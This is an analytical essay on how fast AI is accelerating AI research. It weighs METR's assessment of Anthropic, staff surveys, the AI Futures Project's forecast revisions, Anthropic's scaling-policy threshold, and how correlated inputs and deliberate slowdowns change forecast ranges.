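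A large speed-up of coding can go with a small speed-up of progress. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time on code, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 60 hours of other work and 5 hours of coding, so researchers finish projects 1.54 times as fast. But they still need chips for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

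software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the same chips, software progress speeds up by 1.54^0.55, or 1.27x. Larger training runs also contribute to overall progress, and faster researchers do not make those runs larger. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, the overall speed-up is 1.18x.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimated that a 4x speed-up of research labour would make AI progress 1.75x as fast. His formula gives 2.14x for software progress alone, which is consistent with the 1.75x estimate if software accounts for about two thirds of AI progress.

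The amount of code people write is different from how fast they write it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In the example above, researchers code eight times as fast but write only 1.54 times as much, because each project needs the same amount of code as before. If researchers really write eight times as much useful code, they must have found a use for the extra code. Kwa (2026) concludes that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in useful code implies a researcher speed-up of more than 2x. Kwa is a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, which some colleagues dispute.

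For example, if research output is proportional to code^0.4 × other work^0.6, eight times the code multiplies output by 2.3. Kwa's conclusion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines for the same job, the useful amount of code has grown only fourfold, which multiplies output by 1.7.

The share of work that AI leads is an even poorer guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI led a quarter of a company's research and did it instantly, while people did the rest no faster than before, projects would finish 1.33 times as fast. AI might also lead experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, which would raise its share without saving time.

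### What companies and their staff report

Most figures for coding and labour are self-reported. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that coding uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, by October 2026 staff using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model, Mythos 5.

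The figure of 12x comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing. METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, listed on its *Featured Research* page, found a median self-reported change of 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work, but METR is sceptical of that result too.

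Experiments give much lower figures than surveys. In a February 2026 METR study, developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks this is too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The true speed-up for coding probably lies in the very wide range between the experimental and survey figures.

Anthropic also estimated in September that its Claude models, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It used its own models to make the ratings. Extrapolating from Anthropic's automation data, Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But the share has been rising this fast for only a few months, so it could follow many different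 curves to 100%. OpenAI says less precisely that it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

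The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The models include three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it included newer models.

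Based on all the evidence METR had seen, most of its staff on the project believe that Anthropic is now improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but it thinks other causes were important in late 2025. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

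METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports his argument that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. METR does not accept payment for such work, which makes its judgement more credible than a company's own, but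 the data come from Anthropic.

METR also lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so progress on messier work may have accelerated less. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model changes in practice.

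### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's estimates to calculate that progress would be 1.7x the historical rate if AI's contribution were the only change. One way to get that figure is to attribute 80% of a doubling in speed to AI on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8 = 1.74. Taking 80% of the extra speed instead gives 1.8x, so the choice of method makes little difference.

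The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters much more. The same calculation gives an AI-driven pace of 1.2x if overall progress has sped up by 1.3x, and 2.4x if it has sped up by 3x. Both figures still treat the 80% as exact, though METR does not.

Greenblatt estimated that progress at 1.75x the historical rate would require about a 4x speed-up of research labour. He had thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI systems were providing a speed-up that large. He wrote that if he came to believe they were, his median forecast for fully automated coding would shorten from four years to about 1.3 years. METR's result is therefore much more surprising than a report that AI makes staff 1.7 times as productive.

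Tadepalli argues that the 80% figure is too high because it credits AI with the effects of more research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers use other compute to test ideas. If AI lets them produce twice as many ideas, the company has a good reason to buy enough chips to test twice as many.

If research labour and research compute both double relative to their earlier trends, software progress doubles too, and by the formula above, labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If the same split applies to the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, AI's share falls from 80% to 44%, and the AI-driven pace falls from 1.7x to 1.4x. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50%. If research compute is responsible for this much of the acceleration, a shortage of chips would slow progress even if the AI systems kept getting better.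 That would be true even if AI also gets credit for the compute because it caused the company to buy the chips.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecast

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, which came before METR's assessment, included a simple method for forecasting an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace the leading company's whole coding staff. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If *u* is the present uplift, *U* the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

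d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo's median values were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one value at a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's values | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
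| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4x | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Final uplift of 32x | September 2028 |

The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys. The rise from 1.25x to 4x in seven months implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest model was above the long-term capability trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. The doubling time is still roughly right if staff always exaggerate their uplift to the same degree, but the forecast date will be too early if they exaggerate more as enthusiasm grows.

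The three authors' overall median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. They judged that AI progress was 70 to 90% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted.

Three months later, they estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of AI 2027. Even in their most aggressive model-based forecast in August, the chance of an AI-driven pace of at least 1.7x by November was less than 4%. All three now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

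They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extending staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a 1.7x pace now | February 2027 |

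Several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. Because the methods share much of their evidence, their agreement is only mildly reassuring. The authors published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

The February 2027 date comes from running the model with many parameter values and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In the typical remaining run, AI already chooses experiments as well as a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic staff telling METR that AI mostly assists people. The date becomes later if the runs must also match a 1.2x speed-up in May, because AI's contribution then grows more slowly than in most runs that match only the November figure.

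Keeping only the matching runs also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose METR's findings were five times as likely if the AI-driven pace really was 1.7x or more than if it was slower. A forecaster who had given the faster pace a 4% chance should then raise that to only 17%, or to 45% if the findings were 20 times as likely. A larger change makes sense only for someone who also thinks the model was probably wrong. Lifland and colleagues do think so, but they could not determine which part was wrong.

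### Evidence from real research tasks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how people inside those companies use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend predicted. Naam thinks one reason for the gap is that benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can grade, while real research is messier.

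This is good evidence against inferring from a benchmark trend that AI will soon handle year-long projects. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, which concerns well-specified tasks at a different company. Naam uses little, if any, Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable figures. AI can also speed up research considerably by doing thousands of short tasks, even if it cannot complete a long one alone. People may give AI harder work as it improves, which would make its success rate rise more slowly than its ability.

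OpenAI says AI played only a minor part in the recent fall in its models' prediction error, which is also some evidence against a large role for AI.

### Anthropic's threshold

Whether Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled also matters for the company's own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. By the time Anthropic reaches that threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from compute or other inputs.

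A 1.7x AI-driven pace is compatible with this threshold, because the factor of two applies to overall progress and AI only has to be a plausible main cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Tadepalli attributes more of the acceleration to another input, which makes this conclusion less certain.

In September, Anthropic found no sustained 2x acceleration attributable to AI. That is a stricter test, and a 1.7x pace would fail it. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, overall progress would have to reach 2.4 times its earlier rate for AI's contribution alone to reach 2x. METR's range includes 2.4x, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would pass the stricter test today.

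Anthropic has become less confident in its public statements that it is below its early warning threshold. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

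### A lasting acceleration or a single jump

An index can rise twice as fast for a year because progress has permanently sped up or because one unusually good model has caused a one-time jump. Anthropic introduced a larger class of model, Mythos, during the period that METR studied. The data from public models alone still fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but thezvi points out that the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

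A combination of a one-time jump and a lasting speed-up is still possible. LessWrong user dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) fits METR's chart quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If that is right, the lasting speed-up is about 1.6x rather than 1.9x, and AI's contribution is about 1.5x, assuming AI accounts for 80% of the gain.

More data should help separate these explanations. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, compared with roughly 15 before. If this reflects only a one-time jump, the index would rise 7 or 8 points in the next six months. If the rate has doubled lastingly, it would rise 14 or 15. The comparison should use models of the same class, since another larger model could produce another jump.

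Finding out whether AI is the cause also requires knowing how fast research compute is growing. If that growth returned to its old rate and progress stayed twice as fast, AI assistance would be the more likely explanation. Anthropic could get more direct evidence by giving randomly chosen teams an older model for a few weeks and comparing their results with those of other teams, although AI's effect on later models would take longer to appear.

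Even if AI alone had permanently doubled the pace of progress, that would not show that progress had become self-sustaining, which requires returns to research above one. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was still too weak to sustain itself. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. A steady 2x pace would look like a steeper straight line on the index, while compounding would make the line keep curving upwards. A year of data with a possible jump in the middle is too little to tell the two apart.

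## How the inputs depend on one another

Spending, hardware progress and algorithmic progress affect one another, and a forecast that leaves this out usually looks more certain than it should. Forecasters estimate the three from different data, so the simplest way to combine them is to give each a range and draw from the ranges independently. This leaves out the dependence, because a high draw for spending is then no more likely to come with a high draw for algorithmic progress than with a low one.

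Take three inputs whose yearly growth rates, in natural logarithms, each have a standard deviation of 0.3. Total growth is the sum of the three rates. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the sum is

0.3 × √(3 + 6ρ)

When a simulation keeps its rates for ten years, the error also builds up for ten years:

| Correlation between inputs | Standard deviation of the yearly sum | One standard deviation after ten years |
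|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.37 | A factor of 39 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.52 | A factor of 180 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | A factor of 1,550 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0.90 | A factor of 8,100 |

The correlation greatly changes the range of the forecast but not the median. If the central value of each rate is 0.4, or about 1.5x a year, effective compute grows a millionfold in 11.5 years. One standard deviation either way gives 8 to 20 years if the rates are independent and 6.6 to 46 years if they are perfectly correlated. Positive correlation makes both early and late dates more likely, and it moves the late end of the range much further than the early end.

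### Why the inputs move together

Better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, and more chips let researchers run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. AI may eventually speed up chip design as well.

The same links can also slow progress. If a very large training run disappointed investors, laboratories would raise less money, buy fewer chips and run fewer experiments, so their algorithms would improve more slowly. Suppose spending, hardware and algorithms each have a 20% chance of a slump. If the slumps are independent, all three occur together in 0.8% of simulations. If a single disappointing result causes all three, they occur together in 20%.

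Some links between inputs are negative, especially over a year or two. When demand for chips surges, a dollar buys less computing. Westenberg (2026), in *Is Compute the New Oil?*, reports that Amazon's cloud business raised one of its hourly H100 prices from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October, although rental prices for older chips normally fall. A scenario that pairs the fastest growth in spending with the fastest growth in price-performance therefore probably overestimates compute in its first years.

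Laboratories also divide the same chips between training and experiments. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projects what happens if every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds a year to the time needed to obtain it. Laboratories could still increase training compute 5x a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share. A laboratory that uses 10% of its research compute for training can double that share by cutting compute for experiments by 11%. Going from 40% to 80% would require a cut of two thirds, which would presumably slow algorithmic progress.

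Past data can make inputs correlated even when neither affects the other. Forecasters often know how fast AI has improved overall but not how much of the improvement came from each source. If two independent rates each have a standard deviation of 0.3, and a forecaster then measures their sum with an error of only 0.1, the two rates end up with a correlation of −0.9, because a higher value for one now requires a lower value for the other. Lifland and colleagues create such correlations when they discard every simulation that does not match METR's estimate of the present speed-up. A run that starts with weak AI researchers is kept only if other parameters make up for them.

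A modeller can enter correlations between inputs directly, but these are hard to estimate because there is only one history to use, and almost everything in it rose. It is often easier to sample a common cause first, such as whether the next big training runs disappoint, and let the growth rates depend on it. The modeller can also compute one input from another.

### Tying algorithms to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker published in November 2025, takes this last approach as far as it will go. The paper starts from two equations:

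Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = constant × A^(−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, E is experiment compute, and A is the factor by which algorithms multiply training compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation is the economists' growth equation with experiment compute as the only research input, so neither human nor AI researchers appear in it.

The derivation has four steps:

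1. Ideas get harder to find as A rises, so A can grow steadily only if E grows too. Its growth rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
2. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The growth rate of the horizon is then γ times the sum of the growth rates of C and A.
3. If laboratories divide research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate *g* as the total. The growth rate of the horizon is therefore γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.
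4. The horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so γ must have been constant as well. If it stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

The authors estimate γ at 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work, so the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows 4x a year, the horizon doubles about every 7 months, which matches the trend since 2019. If compute grows only 2x, the horizon doubles about every 14 months.

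To test the fourth step, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. If γ is constant, log horizon plotted against log compute should be a straight line in each family. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. After allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own intercept, they found that a single slope explained 91% of the variation across all 30 data points.

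The points flatten somewhat at the top, probably in part because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model short of data. The authors used Hoffmann's formula to replace each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error, and the fit rose to 95%. A curve fits better still, at 97%. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, which seems right for a test on two model families. The test also covers only γ, not the first step.

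The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as the press reported them in September 2025, and assumes that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. After 2030 it keeps growing at the rate projected for 2029–2030. Under these assumptions, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

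The delay is longer at 80% because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which puts it 14 to 18 months behind at the old pace. If growth falls to a third of that pace, those months of progress take three times as long, which adds 2.3 to 3 years to the delay. Longer tasks have longer delays for the same reason. If returns to compute are diminishing, as the curved line suggests, the delay grows further, from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50%.

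OpenAI has since raised its spending plans considerably, so the seven-year delay is out of date. The delay should now be shorter, but the size of the change depends less on the new total than on how steeply spending rises at the end of the plan, because the forecast extends the plan's final-year growth rate indefinitely. The assumption of steady horizon growth is also weaker now, since METR's data from 2024 on show a much shorter doubling time. If horizon growth sped up while compute growth did not, the ratio between the two growth rates is not constant.

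The larger limitation is that the second equation rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. It doesn't include labour, so automated researchers would add nothing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts the need for compute to run experiments among the strongest objections to such an explosion, and the equation assumes this objection is correct. Adding human researchers to the equation changes little, since halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes staff grow 1.6x a year, and AI labour could grow far faster. The forecasting paper acknowledges this and offers its forecast only for the period before an explosion, if there is one. For that period, the forecast is a useful extreme case in which algorithmic progress depends completely on compute. The opposite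 extreme is a forecast in which algorithms improve at a fixed rate whatever happens to compute.

### Deliberate slowdown as an input

Companies and governments can also slow AI on purpose, and most forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, leave this out. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi is more doubtful about 2027 and adds that the dates move later if laboratories or governments act together to limit progress.

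Leaving slowdowns out is a reasonable way to ask a technical question, but a reader who wants to know what will actually happen needs an unconditional forecast. Take a milestone with a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody intervenes, and assume a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, after which only one in five of the simulations that would have made the date still do. If the slowdown is equally likely in every simulation, the unconditional probability is

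0.5 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 38%

But people are more likely to intervene when AI is improving alarmingly fast. If the chance of a slowdown is 45% in the fast half of the simulations and 15% in the slow half, it is still 30% overall, but the unconditional probability falls to

0.5 × (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.2) = 32%

"Assuming no slowdown" is ambiguous here as well. In the second case, half of the simulations would reach the milestone if nobody could intervene. Among the simulations in which nobody chooses to intervene, only 39% reach it, because people are less likely to intervene when progress is slow. A forecaster who confuses the two figures will get the unconditional probability wrong.

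Some proposals would build this dependence into policy. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested the prediction error of its base models as a measure that could help with pacing. If a regulator adopted this measure, a fast fall in the error could trigger a slowdown.

The size of a slowdown is as uncertain as its probability. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026, and argues that competition keeps such pauses short because rivals can use the time to release better models. A few weeks hardly matter in a forecast measured in years. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, however, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, but it shows that a slowdown could move a forecast date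 by more than most technical inputs do.

Some proposals fall between these extremes and would move compute to other uses. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest audited disclosures of how companies use their compute, together with a limit on the share that goes to improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

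Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's equation gives a similar answer. In Larsen and Dean's example of a disclosure, 64% of compute goes to research on capabilities, so limiting that share to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute keeps growing 3x a year, research compute returns to its old level in 1.3 years. Because the limit doesn't change the growth rate, it delays every later milestone by about that long. A policy that slowed the growth of compute would cause a delay that kept getting longer.

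A modeller still can't add the same delay to every simulation. Another proposal from the AI Futures Project would allow companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This rule would slow progress only a little if AI contributes little to research, but a lot if progress is about to become very fast. A slowdown can also make later progress faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that under the plan in *AI 2040*, chips and banned software techniques would accumulate for years, and a project that broke the rules could use them all at once and perhaps reach superintelligence within a week. The simulations with the longest delays might therefore need the steepest growth afterwards.

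There is little evidence for estimating the probability of a slowdown. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to prepare for internationally coordinated pacing, according to the think tank IFP. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects some attempt at pacing in the near future but complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice. A strict American law in 2027 therefore looks unlikely,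 while the probability over ten years is very uncertain.

A forecast of when AI anywhere in the world will reach a given level must also cover countries that do not slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods. A simulation that slows American progress but leaves Chinese progress unchanged would therefore show China catching up too soon. China also has less compute to make up the difference. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one.

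### Testing several inputs at once

Modellers usually check how much an input matters by changing it while they hold the others at their central values. This takes little computation and is easy to understand, but it misses dangers that arise only when several inputs change together. For example, the three growth rates discussed earlier each have a central value of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and a safety plan might need eight years before effective compute has grown a millionfold. Raising any one rate by a standard deviation shortens the time to that growth from 11.5 years to 9.2, which is still enough for the plan, but raising two shortens it to 7.7 years, and the plan fails.

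Joint sampling draws all the inputs together in each run and counts how often the plan fails. The plan fails in 16% of runs if the rates are independent, 24% if their correlation is 0.5, and 28% if it is 1. A modeller can also measure how much of the uncertainty comes from combinations of inputs, which was nearly a third in Tadepalli's model. The estimated probability is only as accurate as the distributions and correlations used. A modeller who ignores the correlations will get 16% however many runs they do.

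Searching for the conditions under which a plan fails, as in the RAND framework for deep uncertainty, requires fewer assumptions. For the safety plan, the search would show that the three rates add up to more than 1.73 in every failing run. This is true whatever the correlations are, so people who disagree about probabilities can still agree on it. They can also track the actual total each year and change the plan if it gets too close to 1.73. The share of runs that fail is not a probability, though, because the analyst chose the runs to cover the plausible ranges, regardless of how likely each run is. The search will also miss any failure that the model cannot represent.

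Forethought's objection to the plan in *AI 2040* is an informal result of this kind. The plan fails when there are many chips that can train new models, many unused techniques, and one project willing to break the agreement. Changing one of these at a time might not reveal the problem, since spare chips do little harm while everyone keeps the agreement. The researchers Nautilus interviewed propose that factories spend a ten-year pause making chips that can run approved models but can't practically train new ones. This would keep the number of chips that can train new models from growing, though unused techniques would continue to accumulate.
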